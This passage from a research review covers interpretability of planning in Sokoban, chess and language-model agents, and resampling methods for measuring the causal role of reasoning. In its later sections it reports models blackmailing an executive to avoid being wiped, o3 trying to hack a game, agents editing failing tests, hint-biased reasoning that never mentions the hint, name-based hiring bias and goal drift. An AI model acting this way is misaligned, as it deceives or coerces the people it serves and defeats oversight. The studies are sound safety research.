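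They then built 400 levels, each with a short route and a long one. In half the levels the agent chose a route to walk, and in the other half it chose a route for pushing a box. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and a vector for the right direction at the start of the long one. This made the agent walk the long way in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer they edited, compared with 28% to 34% for random vectors. In the box levels, the edits made it push the box the long way in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random vectors.

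Bush and colleagues repeated the "never" edit at every step, so their results show that the agent follows a plan that researchers keep in place, but not that a single edit early in a level would determine all the agent's later moves.

### Walking in circles to buy time

The network's plan is incomplete when a level begins. If researchers make the network process the first board several times before moving, the plan becomes longer and more accurate. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, six of these thinking steps raise the success rate by 4.7%. Much of the benefit comes from levels where putting the first box on a target too early blocks the others.

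The agent also finds this extra time for itself. It sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box and ends up where it started. Each step costs points and the board at the end is exactly the same as before, so the walk looks like a mistake. Taufeeque and colleagues call it pacing and argue that it gives the network time to plan:

- Most of these cycles begin in the first five steps of a level.
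- Plans are worse at the start of a cycle than at comparable moments elsewhere, with F1 scores of 51% and 68%, and they improve about 60% faster during the cycle.
- Six thinking steps at the start of a level eliminate about three-quarters of the early cycles.
- When the researchers retrained the network with a cheap "do nothing" action, it often stood still instead of walking in circles, and the total number of steps it spent on the two stayed about the same.

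In another test, they replaced each cycle with an equal number of thinking steps just before it began. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then made the same moves as before for at least 30 steps, so the walking itself evidently didn't matter.

Pacing affects the agent's later moves only through its internal state, because the cycle leaves the board unchanged. An explanation that linked the moves only through the board therefore couldn't show why the agent pushes a box after the cycle but not before.

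### How the network extends a path

These probes show that the hidden state contains a plan, but not how the network produces it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the algorithm from the weights. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that 59 store parts of paths in a form that can be read without a probe. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value at a square means that when a box is on that square, the agent will push it right.

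The network builds a path by extending it from both ends. Consider one row of the board, and let r(x) be the activation of the box-right channel at square x. A simplified version of the update, which leaves out the network's gates and the limits on its activations, is

r(x) ← r(x) + w·r(x−1) + w·r(x+1) + b(x) − v·d(x)

The two terms with w copy activation from the neighbouring squares. The term b(x) is what the network adds when it detects a box, target or wall nearby, and d(x) is the activation of the box-down channel at the same square.

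Suppose a box is on square 1 and the target is square 5. The agent has to push the box right from squares 1, 2, 3 and 4. At first, b(x) activates the channel at square 1, because a box is there, and at square 4, because a push from there would reach the target. One update extends the path forwards to square 2 and backwards to square 3, which completes it. The same update would also activate the channel at square 5, where the box should stop, but a negative b(5) cancels this.

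Paths can turn corners because other kernels copy activation from one direction's channel to another's. These kernels have smaller weights than the ones that extend paths in a straight line, so paths tend to turn only when they can't continue straight.

The same connections that extend a path also erase it when it reaches a dead end. If square 3 is a wall, b(3) is strongly negative, which makes r(3) negative. The next update lowers r(2), and the one after that lowers r(1). Once the path is erased, an alternative can form.

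If two routes leave the same square in different directions, their channels suppress each other, as the −v·d(x) term does here, and the stronger route soon eliminates the weaker one. Channels that store pushes more than about ten steps away are exempt from this competition. They are useful when two boxes must cross the same square in different directions at different times. The second push stays in a long-term channel until the agent has made the first, and then moves to a short-term one.

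The network still has to turn a route for a box into a move for the agent. To push a box down, the agent must stand one square above it, so the agent channels copy the box's route shifted up one square. They also extend a path from the agent to the box. Four other channels pick out the direction stored at the agent's current square, another four spread that direction across the whole board, and the final layers read the move from the second four. After the agent moves, the new board input cancels the part of the plan the agent has just carried out.

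The result for one tick extends to a series of ticks without further work. Each update takes a board and a set of partial paths and produces another set of partial paths in the same format, so there is no obvious problem with the fit condition. The description is the same length whether the plan has five moves or fifty.

### Testing the account

In the 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues tested many parts of this account by intervening on the network. To test the claim about memory, they deleted what channels had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute it from the current board. This cut the solve rate by 58% when done to all 59 path channels, by 41% when done to a random 37 of them, and by 10% when done to the 37 other channels.

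They also edited channels to make the agent choose a different move, using 10,000 moments from standard levels. The table compares the results with the best from the 2024 probes.

| What the researchers edited | Cases in which the agent's move changed as intended |
|---|---|
| Next-move channels that cover the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next-move channels at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
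| Agent path channels | 53.2% |
| Box plan, using a probe | 82.5% |
| Agent plan, using a probe | 20.7% |

The first two results are unsurprising, since those channels lie just before the output. The scores for the path channels are better evidence about planning. Agent paths score lower partly because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was pushing one.

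To test how the network abandons dead ends, the researchers made the negative activations at obstacles positive. In one level, the network then planned a route straight through a wall. Across 512 levels, the edit stopped the neighbouring part of a path from fading in 85% of cases for long-term channels and 49% for short-term ones. Short-term channels also become negative for other reasons, such as competition between routes, which may explain the lower figure. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the connections between the competing channels left both routes active.

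The most impressive test separated the account based on kernels from a simpler explanation. According to the kernel account, the agent prefers whichever route connects first. Short routes usually connect first, so the agent normally takes the shortest route, as it would if it simply preferred short routes. To tell the two explanations apart, the researchers started the network with two nearly finished routes in its hidden state, one 13 squares long and one 7, each missing its last two squares. The network chose the longer one, which a preference for short routes would not predict. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter.

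Studying the weights also changed the researchers' view of the algorithm. In 2024 they had concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and choose between them by comparing their values. They had looked for such values with a probe and found none. The 2025 account, however, includes competing path segments, and the strength of their activations helps determine which one the network keeps.

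### What the account leaves out

The researchers call their reverse-engineering partial. They could not label 21 of the 96 channels. They cannot explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why moving an obstacle or the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan. Four more networks, trained separately, contained similar channels and kernels, which suggests that the main mechanism isn't an accident of one training run.

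Their tests also change one part of the network at a time. None replaces the network with the written account for a whole level and compares the moves. The evidence is therefore stronger for the main parts of the mechanism than for the claim that those parts, chained together, predict a full game.

Long chains can fail on larger boards. A rule that extends a path one square at a time should work on a board of any size. In 2024, the team replaced the network's final layers with probes so that it could play on bigger boards, and it solved some three to four times larger in area than those it had trained on. But on simple zig-zag levels, it always succeeded up to 15 × 15 and always failed from 16 × 16, regardless of how much computation time it had.

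The 2025 paper explains why. Activations fade as a path gets longer, and on a large board the plan runs out after 10 to 15 squares. Multiplying the weights that maintain the hidden state by 1.2 let the network solve zig-zag levels up to 25 × 25. (The paper's main text credits a factor of 1.4 with solving a 40 × 40 level, but its appendix reports that this factor made the plan on such a level loop and become chaotic.)

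The rule "extend the path by one square" accurately describes each update, but it doesn't predict the result of twenty updates because it omits a small loss of strength that accumulates. An explanation that predicts long runs must include the size of the weights as well as their pattern.

### Rhymes planned at the line break

Language models also make some plans in advance. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku finishes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It might have written this line without planning its ending, and looked for a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

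The attribution graph for "rabbit" suggests that the model planned the rhyme before writing the second line. At the line break, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit", which then contributed to the choice of the last word. The rabbit features also appeared in the graph for "like", where they promoted features for making a comparison. The model apparently chose its earlier words so that "rabbit" would fit at the end.

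To test this, the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and activated a feature for "green", trying one token position at a time. This changed the final word only when they did it at the line break. Suppressing only the rabbit features changed the middle of the line to suit "habit". When they let the model rewrite the whole line after an edit, it restructured the sentence to lead up to the new ending.

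They also injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After the line "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, the injections led the model to write about a meadow's green or a lone white rabbit. One of the published successes ends in "hare", so the model sometimes used a word with a similar meaning instead.

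The plan influences later words through activations cached at the line break, which are available to every forward pass that generates the second line. The same cached state therefore helps cause several outputs, including "like" near the middle of the line and "rabbit" at the end. Graphs of the separate passes would each contain the same planning features, but an explanation of the whole line needs to describe them only once.

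This is a case of composition within a language model, but the plan covers only one line of verse, whereas the DRC's plan in Sokoban covers about fifty moves. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their tools missed some of the features. The experiments show that several forward passes read the same state, but unlike the Sokoban account, they don't identify a rule by which the model revises its plan as it writes.

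### Looking ahead within one pass

A chess-playing network can look several moves ahead without keeping any state between moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a network from Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. The full engine searches through possible continuations, but they examined the network alone, without search, so that it chose each move in one forward pass. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token.

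"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" describes an experiment on about 22,500 puzzles that Leela Chess Zero solved and a weaker network did not. In each puzzle, the player makes the first move, the opponent replies, and the player makes the third move. The researchers replaced the network's activations, one square at a time, with activations from a slightly altered position. In the tenth layer, doing this to the square where the third move would end reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among unrelated squares averaged 0.55.

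One attention head in the chess network often carries information from the square where the third move ends to the square where the first move ends. Setting one number in its attention pattern to zero reduced the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, although its look-ahead varies a lot with the position.

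The version of the network used in the 2024 experiments takes only the current board as input. It keeps no record of its plan, so it has to compute everything again on its next turn. A future move represented in one pass therefore helps explain the current choice, but it predicts the later move only if the later pass produces the same result.

The network doesn't always act on its look-ahead either. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) used a version of the logit lens to decode a move from each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output was different. The same filters gave 23,601 puzzles that the network solved, so these failures are common. Most of the lost solutions involved sacrificing a piece, and the network usually played a quiet move instead.

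The look-ahead mechanism was working in these puzzles. The square of the third move still mattered causally, and a probe could still predict that move with up to 79% accuracy. The researchers think that late layers shift the network towards safe play and override the solution. Steering the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats recovered 72% of the lost solutions. In a broader set, though, the steered network also solved 34% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the steering must do more than remove an override.

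Anyone who found the look-ahead circuit and assumed that it determines the move would have predicted the wrong move in every one of these puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues included a puzzle only if the network would favour each later winning move once somebody had played the earlier ones. The network's failure to choose the first move therefore keeps it from playing a combination it could otherwise finish.

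### Comparing Sokoban with a language-model agent

The Sokoban account composes well for four reasons, and a language-model agent has each of these advantages only in part.

The DRC keeps its plan in a compact, persistent state. On a standard board, its 96 channels contain 9,600 numbers, each tied to a particular square, and the network overwrites them when the plan changes. A language-model agent has persistent state too, but it consists of a growing text and the activations cached for it, and no map shows where in them a plan will be. The model also can't overwrite what it has already cached. If its plan changes at step 20, the plan from step 5 usually stays in the context, and an explanation has to show whether later steps follow the old plan or the new one.

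The DRC also applies one update rule at every tick. A language model does too, in a sense, because its weights are the same in every pass. But the DRC uses a few small kernels for the same job each time, while an agent may read a web page at one step and debug code at the next, probably with quite different circuits. The Sokoban researchers could also read the DRC's rule from its weights, so it applies to every board, whereas an attribution graph applies to one prompt. An agent's closest equivalent to this rule may be a routine that it repeats, such as running the tests, reading the first error and editing the file. If the same circuits drive every round, one account could cover them all, but researchers would have to show this.

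Sokoban is a small environment with known rules. The agent has four possible moves, the whole board is visible, and the same move in the same position always has the same result. Researchers can therefore work out exactly what the agent would have seen had it moved differently. The DRC has learned some of these rules, since its kernels encode how a push changes a box's position. A coding agent in a copied file system works under fairly similar conditions, but an agent that uses live websites or writes to people does not.

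Finally, most of the tests used levels from the same collection as the training levels. Even small changes to a level can matter, since adding a single row and column to a zig-zag board was enough to make the network fail. Agents regularly meet tasks and contexts that nobody has tested, and researchers often have no simple measure, such as board width, of how much these differ from the ones they have studied.

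Unlike the DRC, a language-model agent can write its plan in plain words. Researchers can read that plan without a probe and edit it without intervening on activations. But the plan may have little influence on what the agent does next. To find out, researchers have to change the text and let the run continue.

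## Measuring what a piece of reasoning does by resampling what follows

Resampling is one way to find out whether a written plan matters. Researchers rerun the model many times from just before the plan and many times from just after it, then compare how the runs end. A recorded trajectory is one draw from all those the model might have produced, and resampling estimates how the odds of each outcome change along the way. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single recorded chain of reasoning is not enough to support causal claims.

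### Counterfactual importance

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, developed the basic measure for models that reason at length before they answer. For a sentence S, it works as follows:

1. Keep the reasoning up to and including S, and let the model finish 100 times. This gives a distribution of final answers, A.
2. Cut the reasoning just before S and let the model finish 100 times. It now writes some sentence T where S used to be, which gives a second distribution, A′.
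3. Discard the runs from step 2 in which T means much the same as S, as judged by software that compares the meanings of sentences.

The counterfactual importance of S is the difference between the two distributions:

importance(S) = D[ p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A) ]

Here ≉ means "differs in meaning from", and D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) log [P(a)/Q(a)]. It is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different, but it doesn't show which outcome became more likely.

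An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer, can miss important decisions. In one example, the model had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs three binary digits and the other four digits need four each. The model was on course to answer 20, counting four for every digit. In its thirteenth sentence it began converting the number to decimal, and resampling shows a sharp rise in its chance of getting the right answer at that point. Forcing an answer there shows no such rise, because the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

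### When a deleted idea comes back

Deleting a sentence may achieve little if the model writes the same thing two sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore measure a sentence's resilience, the number of rounds of resampling its idea survives. They resample from the sentence and look for the closest match in the new text. If the match is close enough, they resample again from there, and they continue until the idea no longer appears.

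They also define a stricter measure of importance, which counts only runs in which the idea is absent from all the later text:

importance++(S) = D[ p(A′ | no later sentence ≈ S) ‖ p(A) ]

Here is an example with invented numbers. A coding agent's change makes a test fail, and the agent writes, "The test must be out of date." In 80% of runs with this sentence in place, the agent edits the test instead of fixing its code. Researchers then cut the sentence and resample 100 times.

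| Runs compared with the original 80% | Number of runs | Agent edits the test | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All resampled runs | 100 | 59% | 0.11 |
| Runs in which the replacement sentence says something else | 60 | 45% | 0.30 |
| Runs in which the idea never comes back | 30 | 20% | 0.83 |

Counterfactual importance is 0.30, and the stricter measure gives 0.83. They differ because the agent returns to the idea later in half of the 60 runs, and it edits the test in 70% of those.

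However, the stricter measure selects runs by what the agent wrote later, and an agent that has decided to fix its code has little reason to call the test out of date. Some of the 0.83 may therefore reflect the decision's effect on the text rather than the reverse.

### Plans and second thoughts

Bogdan and colleagues measured counterfactual importance in a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

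Sentences that stated a plan or expressed doubt, such as those beginning "Wait", had more counterfactual importance than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. A smaller model showed a similar pattern. When importance was measured using forced answers instead, calculations scored highest.

Calculations are necessary to solve these problems, but they score low under resampling because the model does the arithmetic in nearly every run once it has chosen a formula. Counterfactual importance shows where the outcome was still open, but it doesn't show everything the answer depends on.

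The researchers then looked for signs of these sentences inside the model. They found attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, which they call receiver heads. These heads attended most to plans, doubts and checks. But the correlation between the attention a sentence received and its effect on later sentences, as measured by resampling, averaged only 0.22. A sentence's position in the reasoning also affects how much attention it gets, which makes the result harder to interpret.

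A more causal test was to block all attention to one sentence and measure how the predictions for each later sentence changed. The results correlated with those from resampling at 0.20 on average, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement was likely because blocking attention aims to isolate direct effects, while resampling also includes indirect ones, but these correlations are too low for either internal measure to replace resampling.

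Disabling 512 of the model's 1,920 heads lowered accuracy from 64% to 28% when they were receiver heads, and to 37% when they were mostly other heads from the same layers. Disabling 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. Receiver heads seem to matter more than average, but they are hardly a compact circuit for reasoning.

### Stated reasons for blackmail

Macar and colleagues used resampling to test whether a model's stated reasons drive its actions. They adapted a scenario in which a model acting as an email assistant learns that its company will wipe it at 5pm and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The model sometimes blackmails him.

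The experiment used four reasoning models and 20 chains of reasoning from each that led to blackmail, with 100 reruns per sentence. Another model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from acceptance to explicit blackmail.

Ordinary counterfactual importance was about the same for every kind of sentence, but the stricter measures differed between kinds. Statements of self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after one to four rounds of resampling and were the least resilient kind in all four models. Their importance on the stricter measure was about 0.001 to 0.003. For a yes-or-no outcome at even odds, this would be a shift of about 2 to 4 percentage points. Sentences that formed a plan scored higher.

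The result for plans is partly built into the measure, because a run in which the model never writes down a plan to blackmail anyone is unlikely to end in blackmail. The self-preservation result doesn't have this problem. Runs without self-preservation statements ended in much the same way as runs with them, and inserting the statements also made little difference.

But this shows only that *writing* about survival has little effect. The emails about the wipe stay in the context throughout, so the model could respond to the threat without mentioning it. Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and don't claim that it settles whether models act to preserve themselves.

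### Edits in the model's own words

An intervention is on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text itself at that point. Macar and colleagues compared on-policy and off-policy edits by inserting sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as ones raising a doubt or an ethical concern. For the off-policy edits, they wrote sentences by hand or took them from different models or from the same model's reasoning elsewhere. For the on-policy edits, they resampled the model at the chosen point and kept sentences with the intended meaning.

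The off-policy edits mostly had effects close to zero, while the on-policy edits had much larger effects and eliminated blackmail for some targets. In conference slides from March 2026, Macar and colleagues suggest that the model ignores or overwrites sentences that don't fit its reasoning.

I think the content of the sentences may explain much of this. One handwritten edit reads "Actually, I'm not sure about this", while a resampled one reads "However, that's speculative" and dismisses a specific idea the model has just produced. Identical words in an identical context would have the same effect whoever wrote them. The edits also differed less in their immediate effects than in their outcomes. The model changed its plan immediately after 67% of on-policy edits and 62% to 65% of the others.

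The advantage doesn't hold on mathematics problems, where resampled sentences had no immediate effect in 32% of cases, compared with 9% for handwritten ones. Even so, someone who tests an account of an agent only with handwritten edits could easily underestimate how much the agent's reasoning matters.

### A hint that the model never mentions

The experiment that matters most for composition concerns a cause that the reasoning never mentions. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint favouring a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They found 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by at least 10 percentage points. For each, they picked a chain of reasoning in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

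They then moved this reasoning, one sentence at a time, into a prompt with no hint. After adding each sentence, they let the model finish 100 times and counted how often it gave the hinted answer. This is like activation patching, but it transplants text instead of activations from another run.

The share of answers that matched the hint grew over the course of the reasoning, usually without a jump at any one sentence. The hint was no longer in the prompt, so it must have influenced the answers through the sentences the model wrote while the hint was still there.

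Some increase was inevitable because every chain ended in the hinted answer, and a model that continues from near the end will almost always give that answer, whatever caused the reasoning. The shape of the increase is more informative. If the model had reasoned towards the right answer and then switched illogically at the end, the share of continuations giving the hinted answer would have stayed low until a late jump. A good control would be to resample chains that reached the same wrong answers without a hint and see whether the share giving those answers rises in the same way.

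The model also seems to have reconsidered less when it had seen a hint, since the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often. Macar and colleagues call the result "nudged reasoning", a real but biased process in which it may be impossible to point to a single lie.

They found something similar in hiring decisions. Qwen3-8B judged identical CVs under different names, and most kinds of sentence changed the chance of an interview by only a few percentage points. Sentences that favoured an interview were slightly more common under names typical of Black women than under names typical of White men. In a separate regression, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for 77.5% of the names' effect on average. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no effect on the decision, because the earlier reasoning had already settled it.

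### Small in each pass, large over the whole

Suppose there are 30 points at which a model might write "Wait" and reconsider. At each point, it does so 10% of the time without a hint and 7% of the time with one, a difference of three percentage points. (These rates are invented, but the relative drop matches the 30% figure.) Over the whole chain, the hint raises the chance that the model never reconsiders from 0.9³⁰, or 4%, to 0.93³⁰, or 11%.

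The KL divergence makes this exact. If P is the distribution over complete texts with the hint and Q the distribution without it, then

D(P‖Q) = Σₜ E[ D( P(yₜ | earlier text) ‖ Q(yₜ | earlier text) ) ]

where yₜ is the token at position t and E averages over texts written with the hint. The total shift is the sum of the average shifts in single passes, and the shift in the final answer can't exceed it. In the example, each point contributes about 0.006 and all thirty contribute 0.17.

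A circuit for one of these tokens could be correct and still leave out the hint's effect. With or without the hint, the model writes something other than "Wait" at most of the 30 points, so the graph would mainly show why it continued its calculation. The hint's contribution would be small, and researchers might well remove it when they prune the graph to a readable size. A correct graph for the final answer might show only copying, as with the swap tracker.

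This is a problem for explanations that rely on a few decisive tokens. Circuits may still be able to explain the hint's effect, because in the equation the whole effect passes through the single forward passes. Researchers could compare activations with and without the hint at every point where the model might reconsider, then average the differences. One short account would cover the whole chain if the same features make "Wait" less likely each time, but not if the hint acts through different features at every sentence. The transplant experiment can't distinguish between these two cases.

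### Resampling agents with tools

In January 2026, Gerson and Aditya reported a two-week project that applied resampling to agents that had a command-line tool. The agents played a version of noughts and crosses against a strong computer opponent, and could either give up points for a hint or cheat by hacking the game. The models were available only through commercial services, which don't let researchers restart a model partway through its reasoning, so Gerson and Aditya resampled whole actions. They ran 20 reruns from before each action and 20 from after it.

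For OpenAI's o3, the most influential action was an attempt to read the opponent's source code. The attempt failed with an error message, so o3 learned nothing useful from it, yet it was more likely to cheat afterwards. The scores don't show whether the attempt or the reasoning that came with it caused the increase. The finding is based on four runs. With 20 reruns, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so the method could detect only large effects.

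GPT-5 showed no such turning point. In one run, its odds of paying for a hint rose gradually over a series of ordinary actions, similar to the build-up in the hint experiment.

Winning or losing a practice game also changed how o3 played the official one, but telling o3 that it had won or lost made little difference. It may therefore be hard to replace an agent's history with a summary.

The result also depends on how the reruns are compared. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) resamples one step, reruns everything after it, and compares the outcomes with that of the recorded run. The later steps also get new random draws, so an irrelevant early step can appear to have an effect. Shah therefore chooses the latest step at which resampling still makes a significant difference. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* gives a four-step example in which an irrelevant step and the decisive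 one always get the same score.

Comparing reruns from before and after each step, as Gerson and Aditya do, avoids this problem. Both sets of reruns resample the later steps, so an irrelevant step scores zero apart from noise. When a run of that four-step example ends in an outcome of 1, the irrelevant steps score 0, the decisive step 0.45 and the step that carries it out 0.05. These scores add up to 0.5, the difference between the expected outcome at the start and the actual one. The scores always add up to this difference because each step is scored from the odds after the previous step. Resampling therefore gives an account of a run whose parts add up by construction, but the account only describes how the odds change and doesn't include the mechanism.

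### Cost and environments that can't be rewound

Resampling takes a lot of computing. For a chain of 144 sentences and 4,200 tokens, 100 reruns from every sentence generate roughly 30 million tokens. For an agent that takes 50 steps, 100 reruns from each step would add about 127,500 steps. *Thought Branches* suggests choosing which positions to resample most heavily. Its hiring experiment resampled each sentence only once but averaged the results over many similar sentences.

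*AGORA* (2026) uses a version that takes less compute, sampling the agent's next action four times with a past step in the context and four times without it. The paper uses 21,523 of these comparisons to train a small model that predicts which past steps matter. However, a step that doesn't change the next action may still affect one ten steps later, which this test would miss.

Rerunning an agent also means restoring its environment. Shah used simulated tools and did not cover real side effects. Software work is easier to rewind, and *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) restores a coding agent's saved state, makes the agent take a different action and lets it continue. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) instead changes the environment's response, deleting one document from a search agent's results and replaying the run from there.

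Even a development environment has a lot of state to restore. DAPLab's *StateFork* (2026), an open-source tool from Columbia University, is meant for agents that have started servers, logged in to services and opened browsers. No such tool can take back an email sent to a client, so researchers have to simulate such actions.

### Finding the mechanism

Resampling can show that a sentence matters but not how the model uses it. In the chain of attribution that Aghzal and colleagues propose, researchers would start from such a result and then look for the circuit. They could also start from the circuit, changing a feature at one step and resampling the rest of the run to see whether the outcome changes as the circuit predicts. That would test a circuit explanation against the agent's behaviour, which patching a single pass cannot do.

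A cause that never varies is harder to find by resampling. If the model writes nearly the same sentence every time, few reruns contain a real alternative, and estimates of the sentence's importance become unreliable. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* points out that a step that never varies scores exactly zero, and that this zero means nobody has measured the step's influence. A goal that an agent pursues in every run could therefore shape everything it does, and resampling its sentences would not reveal that influence.

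## Goals and personas as variables that persist across steps

Resampling can't measure a goal that an agent pursues in every run, but researchers might be able to read such a goal from the model's activations. This suggests a middle course between explaining every forward pass and ignoring the model's internals. Researchers would find a few internal quantities that change slowly over a trajectory, work out how each step updates them, and use them to explain the agent's actions. The Sokoban network's plan state is close to such a quantity. A language-model agent might have similar quantities that represent its goal or the character it is playing.

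### What such a variable must do

Let zₜ be a quantity that researchers read from the activations at step t, such as the projection onto some direction. To explain behaviour over a run, it should be:

- Readable: the same procedure gives a meaningful value at every step.
- Predictive: the value helps to predict later actions, even for someone who has read the recent text.
- Causal: changing the value changes those actions.

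A full explanation also needs an update rule,

zₜ₊₁ = g(zₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

where aₜ and oₜ are again the model's output and the observation at step t. The explanation would then stay the same length however long the run lasted.

A variable's predictive value is easy to overrate. Since the full text and the weights determine the activations, zₜ is at best more convenient than the text. Suppose a coding agent cheats 30% of the time when its tests have just failed. If zₜ is high in half of these cases, and the agent cheats in 50% of those and 10% of the others, then knowing zₜ reduces the average uncertainty about cheating from 0.88 bits to 0.73. But if the last few messages already distinguish the high-zₜ cases from the others, zₜ adds no information.

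### Maps and plans in a grid world

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for internal signs of a goal in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model had to reach a goal square in a maze, one move at a time. The mazes ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and the prompt showed the whole current grid before each move.

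The agent's behaviour already suggested that it was pursuing more than the goal in its instructions. When two equally short paths led to the goal square and one of them contained a useless key, the agent picked up the key in 67% of runs. The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with progress because of games in its training data.

They then trained a probe to identify the contents of each square from activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason. A small neural network got about 70% of squares right, and up to 76% on 11 × 11 grids, where a linear probe got only 39%. The decoded maps usually marked the agent and the goal in the right area, but also marked neighbouring squares and missed many walls.

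A second decoder tried to predict the agent's next ten moves all at once. Reasoning changed what both decoders could recover:

- Accuracy for the map fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% afterwards.
- Accuracy for the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%.
- For sequences of five or more moves, activations from before reasoning worked better, but the decoder got the first five moves right in only 7.3% of cases.

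Random guessing would get five moves right 0.1% of the time. That baseline is easy to beat, because a path through a maze often repeats the same move. Arghal and colleagues think reasoning shifts the model's representations from the wider layout to the immediate choice of action.

The decoded map seemed to explain some of the agent's mistakes. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded one, which suggests that the agent had misread the grid rather than abandoned its goal. Overall, though, reading the real grid from the prompt would have predicted the agent's moves better than using the probe. Averaged over grid sizes, about 87% of the moves were optimal on the real grid, compared with 82.5% on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues point out that this comparison reduces the probe's output to one position each for the agent and the goal,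 which hides the probe's uncertainty.

After the model has reasoned, the text also seems to predict its move better than the activations do. By then the model assigns its chosen move a probability close to 1, so the text almost determines the choice, but the decoder still gets a third of the moves wrong.

To test whether the map affects the agent's moves, the researchers moved the agent or the goal so that the right move changed, then patched in activations from the altered grid. Patching any one of three layers never changed the move in 456 attempts. Patching every layer did change it, but according to the paper's main text, only at the grid's tokens or just before the action. Replacing the activations in every layer at the grid's tokens is much like editing the grid, so it doesn't show that the model uses the map that the probe decodes.

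The map may therefore reflect little more than the prompt, which restates the grid at every move. A better test of persistence would hide part of the grid, so the agent had to remember what it had seen. The researchers tried this, but the agent kept walking into known dead ends and rarely reasoned about its past moves. GPT-5.1 Thinking, a much stronger model, had similar trouble. The researchers left this version for future work.

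### Goal drift in trading agents

An agent in a longer task may gradually stop pursuing the goal it was set, which researchers call goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it by putting agents in charge of a simulated share portfolio. The system prompt set a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio, and emails and news articles then pushed the agent towards a competing goal, such as profit. Their main score is

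drift = share of budget invested according to the goal in an undisturbed run − the same share in the test run

so an agent that falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.2. If the share rises instead, the score is zero.

All four models drifted to some degree. When the system prompt simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. A more emphatic prompt reduced drift in every case.

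In a harder version, agents were told to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. They drifted more when the temporary phase was longer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet adhered almost fully to its assigned goal even after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps.

Arike and colleagues tested whether drift happens because an internal representation of the goal fades as the instruction gets further away. They replaced the temporary phase with one repeated token, keeping the length the same. Drift was much lower in nearly every case, so distance alone doesn't explain it. They then kept the user's messages from the temporary phase but replaced the agent's replies and tool calls with random strings. Drift increased with the number of meaningless replies. They conclude that agents tend to copy the pattern of their own earlier behaviour,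 but they call the evidence suggestive, and most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found further evidence that the context carries the drift. Newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps in the same simulation. But when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal. These models share no activations with GPT-4o mini, so the drift must have reached them through the transcript and portfolio they inherited.

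A goal can outlast the instruction that set it. Menon and colleagues rewrote the system prompt after 15 steps to reverse the goal, but left the agent's earlier messages in place. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, while Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal.

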